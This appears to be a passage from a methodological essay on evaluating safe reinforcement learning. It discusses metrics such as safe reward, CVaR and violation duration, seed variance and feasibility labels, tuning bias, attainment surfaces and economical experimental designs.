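$$\text{safe reward} = \frac{\text{total return from clean episodes}}{\text{number of episodes, clean or not}}.$$

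These are seven of the eleven methods on the harder Goal task with the Point robot:

| Method | Return | Cost | Safety probability | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 0.34 | 2.2 |
| PPO-Lag | 2.8 | 42 | 0.47 | 1.3 |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 0.68 | 1.6 |
| RCPO | 0.0 | 12 | 0.85 | −0.01 |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 0.86 | −1.3 |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 0.88 | −2.2 |

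CUP has the highest return and FOCOPS the highest safe reward. C-TRPO, which is related to CPO, has the lowest cost and the highest safety probability. SB-TRPO doesn't lead on any of the four measures, but it comes first under Wagner and colleagues' own rule, which compares safe reward only among methods with a safety probability of at least 0.5 and so excludes FOCOPS.

That threshold is low for a paper that treats any violation as catastrophic. SB-TRPO had a violation in about a third of its episodes, with an average cost of roughly 56 in those episodes, but its average of 18 over all episodes would satisfy the customary limit of 25. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that every method falls short of near-perfect safety on the harder tasks, and recommend additional safeguards for deploying SB-TRPO.

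Safe reward is the safety probability multiplied by the average return in clean episodes, meaning those without violations. FOCOPS scores 2.2 because a third of its episodes are clean and their average return is about 6.5. The other two-thirds count as zero, whether the robot touched a hazard once or spent half the episode inside one, so they score the same as an episode in which the robot stayed parked.

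When returns are negative, violations raise the safe reward. Suppose a robot has a return of −2 in every episode. Its safe reward is −2 if it never commits a violation and −1 if it commits one in half its episodes. This is why CPO's safe reward (−1.3) is higher than its return (−1.5). Wagner and colleagues partly guard against the problem by marking negative scores in red and excluding those methods when they pick the highest safety probability. Reporting the average return of clean episodes (about −1.5 for CPO) next to the safety probability would avoid the problem entirely.

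Wagner and colleagues also varied β from 0.6 to 0.9. Higher values gave a higher safety probability and a lower return, and the results formed a nearly straight frontier. Most baselines fell below the frontier or had negative returns.

Safety probability and safe reward are both averages over episodes, so an operator can still mix policies by picking one at random for each episode. One variant of SB-TRPO, which trains an extra network to predict future totals, had a safe reward of 5.0 and a safety probability of 0.51 on Point Goal at β = 0.75. Using that variant in 65 per cent of episodes and leaving the robot parked in the rest would give a safe reward of about 3.3 and a safety probability of 0.68, if a parked robot never incurs a cost. That is twice the main version's safe reward at the same safety probability. SB-TRPO may well beat the ten baselines here, but its main version is some way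 below what was achievable.

### Is a zero limit fair to the baselines?

Most of the baselines were built for positive limits and have particular trouble with a limit of zero. Wagner and colleagues note that, because cost can't be negative, a Lagrange multiplier can then rise during training but never fall. If it starts too low, the agent may stay unsafe for a long time, and if it rises too high, it stays too high. The proof by Paternain and colleagues that the duality gap is zero also doesn't apply, because it assumes that some policy has a cost strictly below the limit.

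Wagner and colleagues reran four baselines on four tasks with a limit of 15. They concluded that the looser limit made the baselines less safe without a matching gain in reward. The swimmer results clearly support them. All four baselines' safety probabilities fell to about zero, which makes sense because a robot that breaks the speed limit for 15 steps in every episode meets the cost limit and never has a clean episode. The other tasks are less clear. Each cell below gives safe reward, then safety probability:

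| Task and baseline | Limit 0 | Limit 15 | SB-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal, RCPO | −0.01 / 0.85 | 1.0 / 0.71 | 1.6 / 0.68 |
| Point Goal, C-TRPO | −2.2 / 0.88 | 1.2 / 0.66 | 1.6 / 0.68 |
| Point Push, C-TRPO | −1.4 / 0.83 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.33 / 0.79 |
| Car Circle, CPO | 0.96 / 0.99 | 8.3 / 0.54 | 7.5 / 0.99 |
| Car Circle, C-TRPO | 0.54 / 0.97 | 11 / 0.69 | 7.5 / 0.99 |

On Point Goal, two baselines that had achieved nothing came close to SB-TRPO under the looser limit, and the remaining gaps in safe reward are about as large as the spread between seeds. On Car Circle, CPO's safe reward rose almost ninefold and C-TRPO's twentyfold, which contradicts the paper's statement that rewards there didn't improve substantially. SB-TRPO still looks much better on that task because it earned 7.5 with hardly any violations.

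It is fair to judge every method by how often it avoids violations entirely, but zero may not be the best training limit for achieving that. A method might have more useful violation-free episodes with a training limit of 5, which can't be determined from results at only 0 and 15. A fairer test would choose each baseline's limit using safety probability and safe reward, as Wagner and colleagues did for β.

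### The worst tenth of episodes

Safety probability treats all violations alike, whereas CVaR measures how bad the worst episodes are. Tetteh and Fleming tested the final policies of five standard algorithms for 100 episodes per training run, with a cost limit of 25. These are their results on the easier Goal task with the Point robot, averaged over three runs (four for PPO-Lag):

| Algorithm | Return | Average cost | CVaR, worst tenth |
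|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lag | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lag | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PPO-Lag | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |

When violation is measured by average cost, CPO is the only feasible algorithm and is Pareto-efficient despite its low return. TRPO-Lag dominates CPO and the other three algorithms when violation is measured by conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead.

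CVaR also leaves out how a method performs outside its worst episodes. CPO's worst tenth of episodes accounts for about 14 of its average cost of 19, so its remaining episodes average only about 6, compared with 40 for TRPO-Lag. An operator who worries about rare disasters might still prefer TRPO-Lag.

On all three navigation tasks, every algorithm had a CVaR between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Tetteh and Fleming then tried four families of stricter constraints on the Goal task, including some that penalised CVaR directly. As the penalties grew, return fell towards zero while CVaR stayed above about 130. On two velocity tasks, however, several methods brought CVaR within the limit and kept their returns, including a Lagrangian method trained with a lower limit. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference depends on whether a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and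 high-return. On the navigation tasks, safe episodes either earned little or were too rare.

Joining points with straight lines is also wrong on a CVaR plot. In the earlier coin-flip example, the mixture of two baseline policies dominated the new method when judged by averages. If each policy's cost hardly varies between episodes, the worst tenth of episodes has an average cost of about 30 for the mixture and 20 for the new method, so the mixture no longer dominates. In general, a mixture's CVaR is at least as high as the weighted average of the two policies' CVaRs, and often higher.

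### One frontier, different distributions

Singh and colleagues designed their survival-game study to find differences that a frontier of averages can't show. They trained agents with four approaches: a fixed penalty per violation, a sweep over linear weights, an adaptive Lagrange multiplier, and a violation budget for each episode. They did 183 runs of a billion steps each, with three seeds per setting. They then tested every agent in the same version of the game, which counted all violations and never ended an episode because of one.

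For the per-episode budget, return counts only while the number of violations $v$ stays within a budget $k$. The agent maximises the average over episodes of

$$\frac{R}{1 + e^{-12(k + 0.5 - v)}} - v.$$

With a budget of one, an agent keeps 99.8 per cent of the credit for its return if it kills one creature in an episode, and 0.2 per cent if it kills two. An episode with no kills can't make up for one with two, because the formula applies to each episode before averaging.

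All four approaches reached the same frontier of average return against average violation rate. Singh and colleagues had expected this, since linear weights can already reach the best combinations of averages. They then compared three agents with similar returns on the task of not killing harmless creatures:

| Agent | Return | Episodes with a kill | Episodes with more than one | CVaR, worst tenth |
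|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode budget of 1 | 34.2 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Linear weight | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The budget agent is best on the last two columns, which match what it trained for. But the Lagrangian agent had more episodes without any killing, so someone who thinks the first death matters most should prefer it. The difference between these two agents is small here but was much larger on a second task, where cutting down too many trees counted as a violation. At a return of about 34.5, CVaR was 1.14 for the budget agent and 3.73 for the Lagrangian one, although one seed collapsed on that task.

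The budget agent also received its running totals of return and violations, which might have explained its advantage. Singh and colleagues therefore gave a linear-weight agent the same information. That agent's CVaR was 1.12 at a return of 32.5, close to the 1.18 of an ordinary linear-weight agent at 32.9. This is good evidence that the budget agent's advantage came from its training objective, though all the results come from one game.

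Mani and colleagues also looked at more than average cost when they tested SHAPO, their change to the training update, with five seeds. On the two walking tasks, both the plain baselines and the SHAPO versions reduced average cost, but only the SHAPO versions consistently reduced a high percentile of episode cost. Mani and colleagues used the 95th percentile for the ant and the 80th for the two-legged walker, because the walker's 95th percentile stayed near one.

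A violation on these tasks is a fall, so an episode's cost is probably either 0 or 1. In that case, the 95th percentile of cost only shows whether the robot falls in more than 5 per cent of episodes, and the 80th whether it falls in more than 20 per cent. SHAPO apparently made falls rarer, which is a benefit, but this result doesn't show how severe the falls are.

### Long violations and harm during training

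All these measures can describe a finished policy, but some harm happens while the agent is learning. Authors define safety during training differently. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it means that every policy the agent tries has an expected cost within the limit, though single episodes may exceed it. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires the constraint to hold with probability one.

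The cost rate measures average harm per training step, so it can be the same for ten one-step violations as for one violation that lasts ten steps. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) proposed expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* to account for how long violations last. For each episode, they divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the episode's length. They then take the highest value in each batch of training episodes and average these values over batches, separately for each third of training and with a focus on the worst batches.

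They tested five algorithms with three seeds on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks and four versions of a small task of their own. In the small task, the agent tries to get close to the centre of a forbidden region. In the hardest version, CPO and WCSAC, an algorithm that limits CVaR, both had a cost rate of 0.11, but in the last third of training CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. In a 50-step episode, those EMCC values correspond to unbroken violations of about 10 and 25 steps.

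After training, the order was reversed. WCSAC had a cost of 0.01 and a higher return than CPO, whose cost of 8.28 was above the limit of 5. WCSAC would therefore look better on a plot that used final cost as the violation axis, while CPO would look better on one that used EMCC.

EMCC tends to be higher for algorithms that collect more episodes per batch, because the maximum of 20 episodes is usually higher than the value from a single episode, even if the agents behave identically. CPO and TRPO-Lag collected 10 or 20 episodes per batch, while WCSAC and SAC-Lag collected one. CPO's lower EMCC is more convincing given its larger batches. But the difference in batch size weakens a comparison on the Circle task, where TRPO-Lag had an EMCC of 0.58 in the last third of training and SAC-Lag had 0.21, although SAC-Lag's cost rate was twice as high.

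An agent that no longer avoids violations can also have a low EMCC. In three versions of the small task, TRPO-Lag learned to drive straight through the forbidden region. In one of them, its final cost was 9.00 and its late EMCC was 0.18, which is exactly one unbroken run of 9 steps out of 50. That was the lowest late EMCC of the five algorithms, even though TRPO-Lag was well over the limit. For this reason, Eckel and colleagues advise reading EMCC together with the cost curve. Using EMCC also means assuming that one long violation is worse than several short ones. This is reasonable for overheating or radiation exposure, but ten separate collisions are probably worse than one collision in which the robot stays in contact for ten steps.

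Rules that end an episode early can distort any of these measures. On the hopper, an agent that falls over early has less time to accumulate cost, so its cost per episode may look low. Dividing by episode length, as EMCC does, partly corrects for this. *SteinGate* (2026) warns that such rules, and caps on cost, can make many episodes' costs cluster near zero or at the limit, which makes the tail harder to estimate. In an extreme case, OmniSafe's early-stopping algorithms have costs of exactly 25.00 with no spread, so their CVaR would also be 25, however dangerously the robot was behaving when the episode stopped.

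## Seeds, tuning and the choice of points

Researchers can only estimate the cost on the violation axis, whichever measure they use. They train a method a few times, test each policy for some number of episodes and plot the averages. Repeating the training and testing would move every point, and near a cost limit a small shift can change whether a method counts as feasible.

### Episodes and training runs

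Some of the variation comes from the test episodes, because conditions differ from one episode to the next. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) ran each trained policy 256 times. On a simulated ant with noisy actions, the return of a policy trained with SAC typically differed from that policy's median by about 119. The typical difference was less than 1 for a policy trained with an evolution strategy, which improves a policy by trying random changes to it.

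The rest comes from training. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares an algorithm to a subspecies of rat and a trained agent to a single rat. Agents trained with the same algorithm differ because their networks start with different random weights and they then have different experiences. Running one rat through a maze a thousand times gives precise information about that rat but very little about the subspecies.

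Both kinds of variation appear in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, a 2026 study of a low-cost robot arm. After 100 demonstrations, one seed of the Diffusion Policy method succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and another in none. The second seed failed all 10 attempts again in a retest, so the two policies probably did differ. After 200 demonstrations, the second seed succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, but in only 2 of 10 when the researchers retested the same policy six days later.

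With $N$ training runs and $M$ test episodes per run, the variance of the measured average cost is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{NM},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\sigma_{\text{ep}}$ the standard deviation between episodes of one policy. The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one. Suppose the two standard deviations are 6 and 40. Three runs with 20 episodes each give a standard error of 6.2. Raising the episodes to 1,000 per run brings it down to 3.5, and no number of episodes can bring it below 3.46. Ten runs with only 20 episodes each do slightly better, at 3.4.

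An author who treats all the test episodes as independent will therefore overstate the precision of a result. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) avoided this in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*. In the hardest setting of a driving simulator, they measured how often an episode's cost exceeded four times the limit, using ten runs of 50 episodes for each method. The rate was 31.6 per cent for PPO-Lag and 19.4 per cent for their own agent. Treating the 500 episodes per method as independent would give a 95 per cent interval of about 7 to 18 percentage points for the improvement. They resampled whole training runs instead and got an interval of 3 to 22 points.

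They also trained a second set of agents with the same configuration, whose rate differed from the first set's by 8.2 points. On the four seeds the two sets shared, the difference was 11.5 points, so reusing a seed number didn't reproduce the result. The 12.2-point improvement is probably real for that setting, but its size is very uncertain.

### How often the feasibility label is wrong

Suppose a method has a true average cost of 28 under a limit of 25, and its training runs vary around 28 with a standard deviation of 6, a spread similar to what Spoor and colleagues measured on several tasks. If the variation is normal, the chance that the measured average falls within the limit is

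$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d - \mu}{\sigma/\sqrt{N}}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the true cost, $\sigma$ the standard deviation between runs and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. With three seeds, the standard error is $6/\sqrt{3} = 3.46$, so the limit lies 0.87 standard errors below the true cost.

| Seeds | Chance of appearing feasible, true cost 28 | Chance of appearing feasible, true cost 26 |
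|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 43% |
| 3 | 19% | 39% |
| 5 | 13% | 35% |
| 10 | 6% | 30% |
| 30 | 0.3% | 18% |

The error is symmetrical, so a method with a true cost of 22 would appear infeasible 19 per cent of the time with three seeds. A table that compares more methods is more likely to contain such an error. If ten methods all have a true cost of 28 and three seeds each, at least one will appear feasible 88 per cent of the time, and the Safety Gym rule would then rank one such method above the other nine.

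This especially affects good constrained algorithms, because an algorithm that uses its whole allowance has a true cost very close to the limit. Its label is then almost random, however many seeds the author runs. On the Goal task, Tomilin and colleagues measured a return of 37.2 and a cost of 25.1 for FOCOPS over ten seeds, against 34.3 and 24.9 for PPO-Lag. They counted FOCOPS as unsafe, so PPO-Lag won the task. In a shorter run with the same settings and three seeds, FOCOPS had a return of 36.8 and a cost of 24.8, and would have won with those results.

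### How many seeds are enough

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) brought this problem to wide attention in reinforcement learning with *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. At the time, papers commonly used three to ten runs, and many reported averages or medians without intervals. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller samples from those runs. They found that estimating the median score precisely would take 50 to 100 runs, and that several published rankings could easily have been due to chance.

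They recommended reporting intervals and replacing the median with the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the runs. The interquartile mean is sensible for return, but for cost it can remove the runs that matter most. If eight runs have a cost of 20 and two have a cost of 60, the mean is 28 and the interquartile mean is 20. The method would look comfortably feasible even though one run in five is badly unsafe.

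Tomilin and colleagues repeated this kind of analysis for safe learning in 2026, with 20 seeds for every method on eight tasks. Averaged over return and cost, the half-width of the 95 per cent interval was about 90 per cent of the mean with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. With ten seeds it was around 5 per cent on Goal and Circle but still around 30 per cent on Push. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree, so an author who stopped at three would not have seen how much the results varied.

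Comparing two methods takes more seeds than many authors expect. For a standard deviation $\sigma$ between runs and a true difference $\Delta$, the usual formula for the number of seeds per method is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

At 5 per cent significance and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, the squared bracket is 7.85. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, calculates that with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds, a gain of 3 points takes 44 and a gain of 2 points takes 99. With a standard deviation of 6 in cost, detecting a difference of 3 would take 63 seeds per method.

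### The best of many noisy points

More seeds don't help much if a researcher then selects the luckiest results. Suppose the researcher tries 25 equally good settings. With normally distributed noise, the one with the best result will appear about 1.97 standard errors better than it is. If each setting has a true cost of 28 and is run with three seeds, the lowest measured cost will be around 21.

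A method with more settings gains more from this. The best-scoring of five equally good settings appears 1.16 standard errors too good on average, and the best of 100 appears 2.51 too good. Choosing among checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved during training, adds to this bias, but less than choosing among separate runs would, because checkpoints from the same run resemble each other. On Atari, for example, Agarwal and colleagues found that an algorithm called CURL appeared better than an older one, DER, partly because CURL's evaluation used a maximum over scores. When they scored DER the same way, it scored far above CURL's published result.

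Usually the settings do differ, and then selection finds a better setting as well as a luckier one. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) separates the two effects. Leaving out errors that all candidates share, the best of $K$ candidates overstates its true quality by

$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured results, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws (1.97 for 25). If half the variance is real, half the winner's apparent lead is real too. The bias is worst when many candidates are nearly equal. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) proposes a correction that takes this into account and shrinks when the winner is far ahead.

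A frontier involves this kind of selection at every point, because drawing it means discarding measurements that look dominated. If you measure one operating point 25 times, with independent errors in return and cost, on average $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/25 \approx 3.8$ of the measurements will be Pareto-efficient. They will form a rising curve that looks like a trade-off, although there is only one true point.

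*Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* (Branke, 2023) describes how noise can push a good solution off the frontier, put a dominated one on it, or lead a user to pick the wrong solution from it. Branke added noise to a set of solutions and scored them with R2, a metric related to expected utility, where lower is better. As the noise grew twentyfold, the score from the measured values improved from 12.7 to 7.1, but the true quality of the solutions that users would have picked got worse, from 13.0 to 13.4. In noisy simulations of a physics problem, *Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms* (2011) also found that lucky outliers made up the apparent frontier. At higher noise levels, re-evaluating the selected solutions did not reproduce that frontier.

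### Equal chances to tune

Unequal tuning can move a whole curve, even without noise. Tomilin and colleagues took their default settings from software tuned for unconstrained walking robots. On Push, FOCOPS won their main comparison with a return of 64.3. They also varied the clip, a setting that limits how much PPO changes a policy in one update. It has no special connection with safety. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the returns of three PPO-based methods from 25–34 to about 81, with costs still within one unit of the limit. FOCOPS doesn't use this setting, and its best result in their searches was 71.2. The sweeps used only three seeds, but a gain this large is unlikely to be luck.

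The choice of baseline can reverse a result. On the racing task, Tetteh and Fleming's agent exceeded four times the cost limit in 8.0 per cent of episodes. A PPO-Lag baseline with closely matched settings did so in 2.5 per cent, and another PPO-Lag baseline in 18.3 per cent. The second baseline differed in its number of updates, starting multiplier and seeds. Tetteh and Fleming concluded that the comparison provided no useful information about safety.

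In their SB-TRPO study, Wagner and colleagues used a library's default settings for the baselines but searched over values of their own method's safety bias. The search was light, and they used one value for every task, so it probably gave SB-TRPO only a small advantage. But their frontier plot compares several versions of SB-TRPO with baselines that had no similar search.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines a fair comparison as one that gives every algorithm "a comparable opportunity to perform well", even if their settings differ. An equal number of tuning runs is a reasonable start, though it favours methods with fewer settings to search. The textbook also advises against selecting safe agents on reward alone. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) tuned all its methods with the same automatic search tool and took cost into account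 for the safe ones.

### Testing again after selection

Tuning always involves selection, so the remedy for the bias is to measure the winners again:

1. Give each method the same tuning budget and publish the ranges searched.
2. Choose settings by a rule fixed in advance that uses both return and cost.
3. Retrain each chosen setting with new seeds.
4. To pick a checkpoint from each run, use one set of episodes for the choice and another for the test.
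5. Plot only the new results, including any that turn out dominated or infeasible.

Retraining matters when the claim is about a method, but fresh episodes are enough to check whether one particular policy is safe. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) found that performance often differed significantly between tuning seeds and test seeds, and recommended using several of each.

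*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the fourth step well. The paper trains every method with ten seeds, chooses one checkpoint per seed using ten episodes, and then tests that checkpoint for 1,000 episodes. Choosing from ten episodes is noisy, but the noise doesn't inflate the published figures. The paper also reports the lowest safety rate among the seeds, so the average can't hide a bad run.

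### Intervals and the probability of feasibility

An operating point needs an interval for return and another for cost. The two errors are often correlated, since a robot that moves more may earn more reward and hit more hazards. Drawing an ellipse instead of separate error bars can show this correlation. To estimate the uncertainty, an author can resample whole training runs thousands of times, keeping each run's return and cost together, and recalculate the averages each time.

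The share of recalculated costs within the limit is then a rough probability of feasibility, but it is unreliable with very few seeds. If three runs have costs of 20, 23 and 24 and the limit is 25, no resample can average more than 24, so the method appears certain to be feasible. A standard calculation based on the t-distribution gives a 95 per cent interval of 17.2 to 27.5 and a probability of about 92 per cent, if the costs are roughly normal and the author has no prior information about them. The probability is more informative than the label "feasible". On Button at a limit of 25, the PID update was the best feasible method in Spoor and colleagues' results, but the same calculation gives it only a 52 per cent probability of feasibility.

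That probability concerns the method's average, but an operator will deploy one policy. If the true average is 20 and the standard deviation between runs is 6, the method is feasible, but about one trained policy in five has a cost above 25. Authors should report that share as well.

### Attainment surfaces

Intervals around separate points don't show how much a whole frontier varies. Researchers in multi-objective optimisation use the empirical attainment function for this, an idea that *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* traces to work by da Fonseca and colleagues in 2001. For a target return $r$ and a permitted cost $c$, with $S$ seeds, it is

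$$\alpha(r, c) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{seed } s \text{ has a policy with return} \ge r \text{ and cost} \le c\big].$$

Suppose a researcher trains a method at two limits with three seeds. Seed 1 reaches a return of 6 at a cost of 10 and a return of 12 at a cost of 30. Seed 2 reaches 5 at 12 and 13 at 26, and seed 3 reaches 7 at 18 and 10 at 24. The researcher finds each seed's best return within a given cost and then takes the median:

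| Permitted cost | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 25 | 6 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| 30 | 12 | 13 | 10 | 12 |

Only seed 3 reaches a return of 10 within a cost of 25, so $\alpha(10, 25) = 1/3$. Repeating the calculation at every cost gives the median attainment surface, which is a staircase on a two-dimensional plot. With more seeds, the researcher can add the surfaces that a quarter and three-quarters of seeds reach and shade the band between them. *HW-GPT-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of language-model designs, uses these surfaces because overlaying the frontiers from several runs doesn't adequately show how they vary.

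The median surface is useful for safe learning partly because it uses returns that individual policies reached. An average over seeds can fall between two very different policies, as may have happened with the cheetah's cost of 284. But each seed's frontier is still built from the best of several measurements, so researchers should test every policy on enough episodes before building the frontier. Methods with more settings also have more chances to reach each target, so comparisons should use the same number of settings for each method.

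### Designs that cost less

Demanding a full sweep from every paper would be unreasonable, because few researchers have the computing resources. A sweep over 25 settings with ten seeds takes 250 training runs per method and task. Comparing seven methods on eight tasks would take 14,000 runs, several times the size of the study by Spoor and colleagues, which used 57,000 core-hours.

Faster simulators make computing time somewhat less of an obstacle. Tomilin and colleagues ran their whole benchmark in two weeks on one graphics processor and estimated that Safety-Gymnasium would have taken close to a year. But only tasks rebuilt for such hardware run that fast.

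A smaller design is usually enough. Two limits with ten seeds each would take 1,120 runs for the same seven methods and eight tasks, twice as many as a single-limit table. Spoor and colleagues advise placing one limit where the baseline's curve is steep, to show how much return each method loses when the limit is tight, and the other where it is flat, to show whether a method stays needlessly cautious when the limit is loose. On a task without recommended limits, a researcher can run the baseline at five or six limits with one or two seeds, choose two limits from the rough curve, and then train every method with new seeds.

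Three limits are better where the budget allows. Tomilin and colleagues tried PPO-Lag at limits of 15, 25 and 35, and found that tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced return much more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased it. With 30 runs, three limits with ten seeds each seem preferable to ten limits with three seeds each if the claim is about feasibility, though the second design shows the curve's shape better.

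Researchers can also save runs by adding seeds only on tasks where results vary widely, such as Push. A fresh test of 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each would add only 3 per cent to a training run of 35 million steps, but would double the length of a run of one million.

The coin-flip comparison can also save training runs. If a new method falls clearly below the straight line between two baseline points, no further sweep is needed. If it lies above the line, the baseline's curve might still pass above the new method, and the best use of the remaining budget is to train the baseline at a third limit, close to the new method's cost.
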